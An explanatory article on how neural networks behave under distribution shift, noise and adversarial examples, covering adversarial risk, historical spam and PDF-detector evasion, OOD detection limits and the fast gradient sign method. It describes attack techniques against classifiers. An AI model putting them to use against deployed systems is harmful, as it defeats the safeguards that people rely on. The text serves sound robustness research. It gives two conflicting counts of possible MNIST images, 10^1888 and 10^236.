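# Neural networks outside their training distribution, under input noise and under adversarial examples

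## What counts as outside the training distribution

Out-of-distribution behaviour is how a machine learning model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Ordinary tests of neural networks do not measure it, because they use data much like the training data. A network that labels photographs almost perfectly in such a test may fail when the camera changes, when the picture is grainy, or when someone has deliberately altered the pixels. Researchers study these failures mainly under the names distribution shift, robustness to noise and adversarial robustness.

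### Training, testing and clean accuracy

A neural network is a function f with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns an output f(x), such as a label. Training fits the function to examples, each pairing an input x with the right answer y. A loss, written L(f(x), y), measures how far the output is from y, and training changes the parameters in small steps to lower the average loss over the examples.

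Statistical theory treats training examples as draws from a probability distribution, called the training distribution, which assigns a likelihood to every possible pair of input and answer. The theory usually assumes that training and test examples are all drawn independently from this distribution. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

Developers hold back some examples during training and then test the network on them. The share it gets right is its clean accuracy. If a network labels 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly, its clean accuracy is 95%. Under the i.i.d. assumption, this estimates its success rate only on new images from the same source, where the true rate is very probably within half a percentage point of 95%.

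### The world, chance and an opponent

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it is used on. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) writes this as P_tr(X, Y) ≠ P_te(X, Y), where tr and te denote training and test, and states that no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data. A claim that a model is robust therefore needs to include the kind and degree of shift.

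Distribution shifts can have different sources. Suppose a hospital uses two networks to process its patient feedback forms. One reads handwritten scores, such as a 3. The other classifies comments, such as "The nurse was wonderful", as praise or complaint.

Inputs may change because the setting or the people change, without anyone trying to fool the networks. A second hospital adopts the system, and its scanner produces paler images, or its patients write the 3 with a flat top. Younger patients write "The nurse was wicked" as praise, although "wicked" nearly always appeared in complaints in the training comments.

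A change to the input may also come from chance. Dust on the scanner glass puts grey specks around a scanned 3, and a patient in a hurry writes "The nurse was wodnerful". Errors that people or sensors actually make are called natural noise. Researchers often imitate them with synthetic noise, such as by swapping two letters at random or adding a random amount to each pixel. Neither kind of noise depends on the model.

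An adversarial example is an input deliberately constructed to make a model err, usually by a small change to an ordinary input. Unlike random noise, the change is chosen for its effect on the model. An attacker might work out which pixels to darken, and by how much, so that a model classifies an image of a 3 as a 7. Another might try different misspellings of "wonderful" in a positive review until the model labels it a complaint. A person would still read the digit and the word correctly.

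The input alone may not show whether a change is noise or an adversarial example, since "wodnerful" could be a typing error or the most effective of fifty misspellings tried against the model. The two differ in how the change depends on the model. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues made this point about spam in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), observing that learning methods that track gradual drift allow the data to change over time, but not as a function of the classifier itself.

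### A boundary that nobody can draw exactly

An out-of-distribution input is one that the training distribution would produce rarely or never. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for methods that detect such inputs, formally defines them as inputs whose probability density under a reference distribution is arbitrarily small. This definition is sound but hard to apply, because nobody can write down the true density of photographs or English sentences, and rarity comes in degrees.

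In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested a standard image network on increasingly brightened test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. Whether the images brightened by a factor of 2 count as out of distribution depends on a threshold that somebody has to pick.

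One geometric criterion counts an input as inside the training distribution if it lies in the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of the examples. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that this criterion excludes nearly all new inputs. It cites a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull as d grows, unless the number of examples exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. For an image of 784 pixels, that is roughly 10^115 examples. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits at that size, has 60,000 training images. Real images are not evenly spread, but the paper reports the same pattern for them, even in a trained network's internal representation. When 30 of the representation's 512 dimensions were used, about 14% of MNIST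 test images and 1% of test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, fell inside the hull. Networks still do well on such test images, so being outside the hull is a poor predictor of whether a network will fail.

Researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" loosely. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work on detection reserves it for inputs from new classes, which would include a letter Q given to the digit reader but not a badly scanned 3. Some researchers also include changed conditions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, class both text from new domains and adversarial examples as changes in the distribution of inputs. Karunanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, treat out-of-distribution data and adversarial examples as distinct forms of shift. *Out-of-Distribution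 Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a more practical definition for safety engineers, based on a system's operational design domain, the conditions for which its safety claims hold.

Defining what counts as outside the training distribution is even harder for large language models. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) describes a general definition as very difficult, if not impossible, and suggests defining it separately for each application. An input irrelevant to the application's task can then count as outside.

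Under any definition, being outside the training distribution is different from being misclassified. Guérin and colleagues point out that networks classify some shifted inputs correctly and some ordinary ones incorrectly. They conclude that engineers should judge a safety monitor by the errors it catches, whether or not the inputs involved are outside the distribution.

### Average risk, worst-case risk and the budget

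Clean accuracy has a counterpart in terms of loss. The average risk of a network f is its expected loss over a distribution P:

R(f) = E[ L(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P.

For an opponent the relevant quantity is different. Let δ (delta) be a change to the input and ε (epsilon) the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. The worst-case risk is

The adversarial risk of a network f is R(f, ε) = E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], where L is the loss, the input x and its label y are drawn from the distribution P, and the maximum is taken over every perturbation δ of size at most ε. It is the average loss when each input is given the allowed perturbation that most increases its loss.

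The expectation is still over ordinary inputs, but the maximum is taken inside it, so the opponent sees each input before choosing the change. Since δ = 0 is always allowed, worst-case risk is at least as high as average risk. It is also at least as high as the risk under random noise of the same size, because an average over the allowed changes cannot exceed their maximum. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note the same relation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which introduced the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack.

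A network's error rate can be far higher under worst-case changes to its input than under random noise. If exactly one of 1,000 allowed changes to each image causes an error, a change picked at random causes an error 0.1% of the time, but an opponent who can find that one change succeeds every time.

The size of a change needs a measure, and for images the usual one is the maximum norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Take four pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

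| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Altered | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Change | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.03 |

The maximum norm of this change, written ‖δ‖∞, is 0.05, so the change is within a budget of ε = 0.05 but not one of 0.04. This norm doesn't depend on how many pixels change, so an opponent could change all 784 pixels of an image by 0.05 and stay within the 0.05 budget. Other measures grow as more pixels change, such as the sum of the absolute changes, which is 0.13 here, and the Euclidean length (the square root of the summed squares), which is about 0.077.

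How large a perturbation budget is fair depends on the data. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, because digital images often store only 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer. For MNIST they allowed changes of up to 0.25 of the range, because each pixel there encodes little more than ink or no ink and people can easily read the altered digits. Text has no equivalent of a slightly darker pixel, so a budget for sentences usually counts edited letters or replaced words.

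### What the opponent knows

A budget limits what an attacker may change, but attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. An attacker who has the parameters can compute the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each input value. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

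White-box access is a strong assumption about real attackers and is mainly used in testing, to represent the worst case. An attacker with black-box access usually still knows something about the system. Biggio and Roli (2017) note in *Wild Patterns* that anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels, and anyone attacking a classifier of animals knows roughly what its training images showed. Authors also use the labels differently. Li and colleagues call an attack grey-box if it uses the model's output scores, while Vassilev and colleagues call it black-box.

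### From spam filters to neural networks

Biggio and Roli trace the study of adversarial examples to work on spam in 2004, and call it a misconception that the field began in 2014, the date many papers give. Vassilev and colleagues mention a forerunner from 1988. By 2004, spammers were misspelling suspicious words and padding their messages with innocent ones. Dalvi and colleagues modelled this as a game in which the spammer loses utility with each alteration and gains it when a message gets through, while the filter's designer anticipates the spammer's best move.

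Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many added words it took to get spam past a filter. They trained two common types of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, then added words typical of legitimate email to spam that the filters blocked. An attacker with no feedback from the filter needed about 150 well-chosen words to get half of the blocked spam through, while one who could send test messages needed 30. Adding random dictionary words instead was counterproductive, because so much spam already contained them.

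In 2013 two groups independently turned the search for such alterations into a general procedure that follows the gradient. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, lowered a classifier's "malicious" score step by step while keeping the input within a fixed distance of the original. They made a simple classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7, although the altered image looked only faintly like a 7. They also attacked keyword-counting detectors of malicious PDF files. Since deleting content can break a PDF, the attack only added keywords, and 5 to 10 additions got almost every malicious file past a linear detector. An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files and attacking that. Neural networks seemed harder to evade at first, which the group attributed to flat regions of the score,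 where the gradient gives the search no direction. Steering the search towards legitimate files let it continue.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the change r with the smallest Euclidean length such that the network f labels x + r as l and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is infeasible for a neural network, so they used an approximate optimiser. It succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

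*Intriguing properties of neural networks* compared adversarial changes with random noise of the same size on three small networks trained on MNIST digits. The networks had error rates of about 2% on clean test images. Adversarial changes computed for each network, with an average size of about 0.06 per pixel, raised its error to 100%, while random noise of the same size left the errors between 2.2% and 2.6%. In a separate test, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly legible, but accuracy was still 51%.

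Other networks also misclassified the altered images, an effect known as transfer. Images made against one network caused 26.2% errors in a differently built network trained on the same 30,000 digits, and 5.9% in a network trained on a separate 30,000. Enlarging the changes to 0.1 per pixel raised these error rates to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size caused less than 3%. The vulnerability therefore could not be specific to a single training run, although transfer was much weaker between networks with separate training data.

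Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network that generalises so well could fail on images indistinguishable from those it gets right. They conjectured that adversarial inputs may be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every test image, much as there is a rational number arbitrarily close to any point on the number line.

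## Why good test results do not show how a model behaves elsewhere

A test set contains a tiny share of the inputs a network could receive. An MNIST image has 28 by 28 pixels, each with 256 possible shades of grey, so there are about 10^1888 possible images. The MNIST test set has 10,000. A computer checking a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^27 of them.

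No one can test all 10^236 possible images, but testing a sample is still useful. Nearly all of those images are speckle that nobody will ever scan, and a random sample estimates an average as well for a huge population as for a modest one. But a sample can miss rare failures, and a failure that is rare in one place may be common in another.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a network fails on a fraction p of its inputs, the chance that n independent tests reveal no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n as the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 0.1%, so the network could still fail 1,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

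The bound holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. Suppose the hospital's digit reader misreads every 3 with a flat top, and one form in 10,000 at the first hospital contains such a 3. A test on 3,000 forms from that hospital has a 74% chance of including no flat-topped 3s. If one form in five at the second hospital contains one, the reader fails on 20% of forms there, which is 200 times the bound, even though the test at the first hospital was sound.

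*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to learn more from a small sample of queries. A language model usually generates text by drawing each word or word fragment at random from probabilities it computes. A harmful answer to a query can therefore have a measurable probability even if it never appears in testing. The method estimates this probability, p, for each test query and tracks how the highest value grows with the number of queries. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest value of −log(−log p) should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries.

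For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries produces a harmful answer with probability 10^−9, and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10^−6. The line then predicts a probability of 10^−4 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 0.2% for the worst of 100,000. Jones and colleagues report successful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis.

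The forecasts assume that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the trend continues beyond the sample. Both assumptions can fail if users find a kind of query that the sample did not contain.

### Networks that a test cannot tell apart

Even a very large test may not show how a network behaves elsewhere, because networks that behave differently there can do equally well on the test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which model it returns may depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training examples.

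"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" illustrates the problem with a simple epidemic model. Its two parameters are the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 5%.

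D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in image recognition by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet with different random seeds. They also trained 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, all starting from one version already trained on 300 million other images. They tested both groups on artificially degraded ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy of each group, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

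| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images was little help in predicting which copies would be most accurate on degraded ones, since none of the correlations differed clearly from zero. Copies with equal accuracy also gave different answers on individual images. On average, two copies disagreed on about 25% of ordinary test images in the classes that ObjectNet covers, and on about 51% of the ObjectNet images.

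Underspecification explains why the copies differed from one another, but not why all 50 did so much worse on pixelated images. For brightness and ObjectNet, the copies differed little, and the average drop mattered far more.

Ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting point of their final training stage, yet their performance varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Linear models can have the same problem. Among 1,000 that predicted eye pressure from genes, all trained mainly on British people, performance on a British test set was only weakly related to performance on other people (a rank correlation of 0.135).

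D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data support a bad rule. For example, a skin-cancer network may rely on the ink that doctors draw around suspicious marks, because ink predicts cancer in the training images. Networks trained with different seeds would probably share this fault. When a training procedure is underspecified, some of the networks it can produce may behave well in new conditions, but the ordinary test cannot identify them.

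### What a bound on the new error requires

Learning theory can limit the error on a new distribution, but only with information about that distribution. The best-known result comes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010), and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a modern account of it. It concerns classifiers with two possible answers, such as praise and complaint. Let S be the source distribution, which supplies the training data, and T the target distribution, where the classifier will work. For any classifier h in a class H,

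ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ*.

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of h on the source and the target. The divergence d(S, T) compares the inputs of the two distributions, ignoring their labels. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between these fractions over all such pairs. The last term, λ*, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that a single classifier in H can achieve.

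The proof compares h with this best joint classifier, h*:

1. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target.
2. That rate is at most their disagreement on the source plus ½ d(S, T), by the definition of the divergence.
3. Their disagreement on the source is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*, because whenever two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong.

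Adding these terms gives the bound, where λ* is the sum of h*'s errors on the source and target distributions. If the source error is 2%, half the divergence is 5% and λ* is 1%, the target error is at most 8%.

Labelled source data give an estimate of the source error, and unlabelled inputs from the source and the target give some information about the divergence. Estimating λ* requires target labels. Suppose that 10% of comments at both hospitals contain the word "wicked", and that the comments are otherwise distributed identically. At the first hospital the word always marks a complaint. At the second it may do the same, or it may always mark praise. The unlabelled comments are the same in either case, so no number of them can show which is true. A classifier that is perfect at the first hospital has an error of 0% at the second if the word marks complaints there, and 10% if it marks praise.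 The divergence is zero in both cases, so the difference in error is due entirely to λ*.

Zhao proves that training data alone cannot guarantee a low target error if the target contains inputs that never occur in the source and nothing restricts their labels. Two target problems can agree on all inputs seen in training and have opposite labels on the new ones. The training data are the same for both, so a learner has no basis for choosing between them. If 20% of target inputs are new, any classifier has an error of at least 10% in one of the two problems.

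The bound is often too loose to be useful for large neural networks. If the class H is rich enough to separate paler scans from darker ones perfectly, the divergence can reach its maximum of 2. The bound then allows an error of 100%, even if the network handles the paler scans well. A high bound is therefore not evidence that a network will fail. In practice, accuracy under shift is often more regular than the theory can guarantee.

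### Confidence far from the training data

A network that reported low confidence on unfamiliar inputs would be easier to use safely. In the appendix of their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether classifiers trained on MNIST digits do this when given pure noise. They generated 10,000 images whose pixels were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and counted an error whenever a classifier assigned more than 50% probability to any digit.

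A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, made this error on 98.35% of the noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8% on its mistakes. It labelled 45.3% of these images as a 5 and none as an 8. Softmax regression, a simple linear classifier, made the error on 59.8% of them. A radial-basis network, whose units respond only to inputs near particular points, made no errors.

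About two-thirds of the noise values fell outside the 0-to-1 range of MNIST pixels, and the noise images had about three times the Euclidean length of a typical digit. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a maxout network on such noise. This brought its error rate on noise to zero without harming its accuracy on digits, but changing the noise by one gradient step fooled the network again.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the structure of a common type of network leads to high confidence far from the data. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

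When an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions. From then on, each class score follows a straight line in α, and the score with the largest slope eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities based on the differences between them, so the probability of the leading class tends to 1. With two classes whose scores are 2α + 1 and 1.5α + 3, the first has a probability of about 95% at α = 10 and 99.97% at α = 20. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical slopes within a region.

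Hein and colleagues proved that as an input to a radial-basis network moves away from all the training points, every unit's response fades to zero and the class probabilities become equal. Such networks are hard to use in practice, however. Goodfellow and colleagues found that radial-basis units generalise poorly, and the deep versions they tried to train had high error even on the training data.

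The ReLU theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values cannot grow forever. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence within the valid pixel range. They used blurred noise, then altered it by up to 0.3 per pixel to raise the network's confidence. The table shows the average probability that ordinary networks assigned to their top class.

| Training data | Ordinary test images | Noise | Noise altered to raise confidence |
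|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100% |

Training the networks to be unsure about altered noise reduced their confidence on it to between 1% and 16%, with little change in test error. The effect in the theorem remained, since scaling up random images far enough still produced 99.9% confidence, although this usually took a larger factor than without this training.

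### The drift towards a constant answer

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions tended to approach one constant answer as inputs became less like the training data, which seems to contradict the theorem. This answer was often close to the best one a model could give without seeing the input. For a classifier trained on ten equally common classes, that would be a probability of 10% for each class.

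One study tested networks trained on eight datasets of images and text, with shifts that included noise, rotation, and drawings in place of photographs. It measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a small model to distinguish it from the training data. The easier a test set was to distinguish, the closer the networks' predictions were to a single constant answer. Networks trained to predict a number together with its uncertainty predicted greater uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, so the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero.

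Each layer of a network multiplies its input by learned weights and adds learned constants, called biases. In the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, unfamiliar inputs produced internal signals that matched the weights poorly and grew weaker from layer to layer. The biases then determined most of the output. After training, their combined effect was close to the single answer that would do best on the training data if the network gave it for every input.

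Both findings can be true because they concern different ways in which inputs can differ from the training data. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content of inputs while keeping their magnitude within the usual range, and their theory assumes inputs of limited magnitude. Hein and colleagues let the magnitude grow without limit. Suppose an unfamiliar image produces a signal 5% as strong as that of an ordinary image, so that the biases dominate. Multiplying its pixel values by 1,000 makes the signal roughly 1,000 times stronger. It is then about 50 times as strong as the ordinary image's signal, and the biases no longer matter.

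The drift is also an average tendency. Kang and colleagues name adversarial inputs as an exception, and they do not yet know which shifts reliably produce the drift. The table above also shows that noise within the valid range can lower confidence but still leave it far above chance.

When a network's outputs drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs, whether this leads to caution depends on what the network predicts. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, choosing any one class earns −3.5 on average, so a network trained to predict rewards drifts towards declining. An ordinary classifier drifts towards equal probabilities but still outputs a label.

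### Limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can add a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs instead of relying on a classifier's confidence. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when such a detector can be learned from familiar examples alone. They call the task learnable if, as training data grow, some algorithm approaches the best achievable performance at a guaranteed rate that holds for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions considered.

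Detecting unfamiliar inputs is not learnable for any useful class of detectors if every combination of training distribution and unfamiliar distribution is allowed. One reason is that the two distributions can overlap. If the same blurred scan could come from either, the better decision depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, and the training data contain no information about that.

Fang and colleagues show that, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, telling them apart is learnable with detectors built from fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, even when there are 10^236 possible images. But when there is a single familiar class, the theory also requires the set of detectors to contain almost every way of dividing the inputs into familiar and unfamiliar, or about 2^(10^236) ways for these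 images.

Detection is learnable under some narrower assumptions. If there are finitely many possible familiar distributions, it is enough that, for each one, a single detector can do nearly as well as possible on both the familiar data and all the unfamiliar distributions considered. Fang and colleagues argue that this condition can hold when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that no detector will work universally and that different settings need different designs.

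Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, describe the existing theory as highly pessimistic compared with how well detection works in practice. They show that several negative results become positive under a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability. Under this standard, the amount of data needed may differ from case to case, so no sample size fixed in advance is enough for every case.

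Tabular foundation models learn from millions of synthetic tables. Given a new table with labelled rows, they predict the labels of further rows without retraining. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) report that these models can fail silently when the new rows come from a different distribution. On one dataset, accuracy fell by 83.5 percentage points. A detector for such changes can also raise the alarm about changes that do no harm.

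One alarm for unfamiliar data needs no labels for the new rows. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to predict the known labels on a set of familiar rows and to make predictions on the new rows that differ from its original ones. If the new rows resemble the familiar ones, the two aims conflict and the loss on the familiar rows stays high. If the new rows are very different, the conflict largely disappears and the loss falls, so an unusually low loss triggers the alarm.

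Nguyen and colleagues tested the alarm on 14 datasets with two models, TabPFN and TabICL. Seven of the shifts were harmful, meaning that accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. With the better model for each dataset, the alarm detected at least 99% of cases in six of the seven and 71% in the other. On tissue images from different hospitals, the alarm detected every case with TabICL but only 19% with TabPFN.

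On harmless shifts, the new alarm had a better overall record than the 15 existing methods it was compared with. On a dataset of personal incomes, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, 12 of those methods still raised the alarm essentially every time, while the new one stayed silent. But on a bank-marketing dataset, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points and the shift counted as harmless, the new alarm went off in at least 98% of cases.

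Nguyen and colleagues proved that the loss on familiar rows is lower when the shift is severe enough, but none of the ten benchmarks they checked met the theorem's condition. The conflict between the two aims still weakened as predicted on nine of the ten, so experiments support the explanation where the proof doesn't apply.

False alarms are hard to avoid when an alarm monitors a model's inputs without labels. A change in the inputs reduces accuracy only if it makes the cases that the model gets wrong more common. The alarm also responds to changes among inputs that the model handles correctly, and it cannot tell these apart from changes that reduce accuracy.

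## The linear explanation of adversarial examples (Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014)

By 2014 researchers could make adversarial examples reliably but did not agree on why they exist. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear functions, which respond to each input value in fixed proportion. This was nearly the opposite of a common explanation, which was that networks are highly nonlinear, so their output can change abruptly and in complicated ways as the input changes. Another explanation was overfitting, in which a network fits accidental details of its training examples.

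An earlier measurement by Szegedy and colleagues had already pointed to a linear explanation. They looked for the smallest average change per pixel that made a classifier mislabel every MNIST training image. It was 0.062 for a linear classifier, and 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with two hidden layers each. The linear classifier was about as easy to fool as the networks, although its output cannot change abruptly.

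### How small changes add up

A linear unit multiplies each input value by a number called a weight and adds up the results. With n inputs, its output is

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where b is a constant. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the output by w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

An opponent with a budget of ε may change each input value by at most ε. The most effective change follows in three steps:

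1. Input i contributes wᵢδᵢ to the change in the output, and this cannot exceed ε times the size of wᵢ.
2. The contribution reaches that limit if δᵢ is +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative. In symbols, δ = ε sign(w).
3. All the contributions then push the output in the same direction. If m is the average size of a weight, they add up to εmn.

Three inputs with weights of 0.06, −0.02 and 0.07 have an average weight magnitude of m = 0.05. With a budget of 0.25 per input, changing the inputs by +0.25, −0.25 and +0.25 raises the output by 0.015 + 0.005 + 0.0175 = 0.0375. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, with the same budget and the same m, the output rises by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8, although no pixel changes by more than 0.25.

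A shift of 9.8 is large for a classifier. If the unit's output goes through the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability, going from −4 to 5.8 raises the probability from 1.8% to 99.7%.

Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography". Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking picture. A linear unit responds to whatever in the image matches its weights, even when the rest is far more prominent.

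### Why random noise does so much less

Suppose instead that each pixel moves up or down by 0.25 at random, and that every weight has a size of 0.05. Each pixel then adds either +0.0125 or −0.0125 to the output, and most of these contributions cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of εm√n = 0.0125 × √784 = 0.35. The chosen perturbation changes the output by √n = 28 times this standard deviation. If the weights differ in size, the ratio is somewhat below √n.

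Random noise will practically never match the chosen perturbation. Only one of the 2^784 (about 10^236) possible sign patterns produces the full shift of 9.8, and even half that shift would be 14 standard deviations from the average.

Two later papers proved versions of this result for Euclidean length. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, showed that the random noise needed to change a linear classifier's prediction is longer than the shortest adversarial change by a factor proportional to √n. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to nonlinear classifiers, provided that the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, is nearly flat. The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it. A random step in n dimensions typically covers only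 about 1/√n of its length in that direction, so it has to be about √n times as long as the shortest path to reach the boundary. For ImageNet photographs, √n is about 400.

An opponent who controls only a small part of the perturbation keeps much of the advantage over random noise. In the 2016 paper, Fawzi and colleagues showed that an opponent who can only combine k randomly drawn patterns needs a change about √(n/k) times as long as the shortest one that fools the classifier. If k is 1% of n, the factor is only 10. They tested the formula on four image classifiers, and with k at 1% of n, the changes were on average 4% to 10% longer than predicted. This suggests that the decision boundaries of real networks are nearly flat close to ordinary images.

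Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the original argument overstates the effect of image size. The shift εmn grows in proportion to n only if the average weight m stays the same. In practice, units with more inputs have smaller weights. Developers usually start training with weights proportional in size to 1/√n, which keeps signals at a similar strength from layer to layer. With weights of this size, the shift grows in proportion to √n. The table compares the two assumptions for a budget of 0.25, starting from the MNIST example.

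| Image size | Inputs (n) | Shift if m stays at 0.05 | Value of m if it shrinks | Shift with the shrinking m | Typical random shift with the shrinking m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14 | 196 | 2.45 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.35 |
| 28 × 28 | 784 | 9.8 | 0.05 | 9.8 | 0.35 |
| 56 × 56 | 3,136 | 39.2 | 0.025 | 19.6 | 0.35 |
| 112 × 112 | 12,544 | 156.8 | 0.0125 | 39.2 | 0.35 |

If the weights shrink as images grow, random noise has the same effect at every image size, but the chosen perturbation still has a larger effect on larger images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that vulnerability grows with √n in most common types of network before training. In their experiments, this growth persisted after training, but it weakened and eventually disappeared as they penalised large gradients more heavily.

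### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Developers favor nearly linear behavior because it makes networks easier to train. ReLU and maxout units are piecewise linear. Older sigmoid units level off at both extremes, but developers tune them to stay mostly in the nearly linear middle of their range.

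The attack treats the loss as if it were linear near the input x:

L(f(x + δ), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + δ·∇ₓL(f(x), y).

The gradient ∇ₓL now plays the part that the weights played for a single unit. The three steps above therefore give the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

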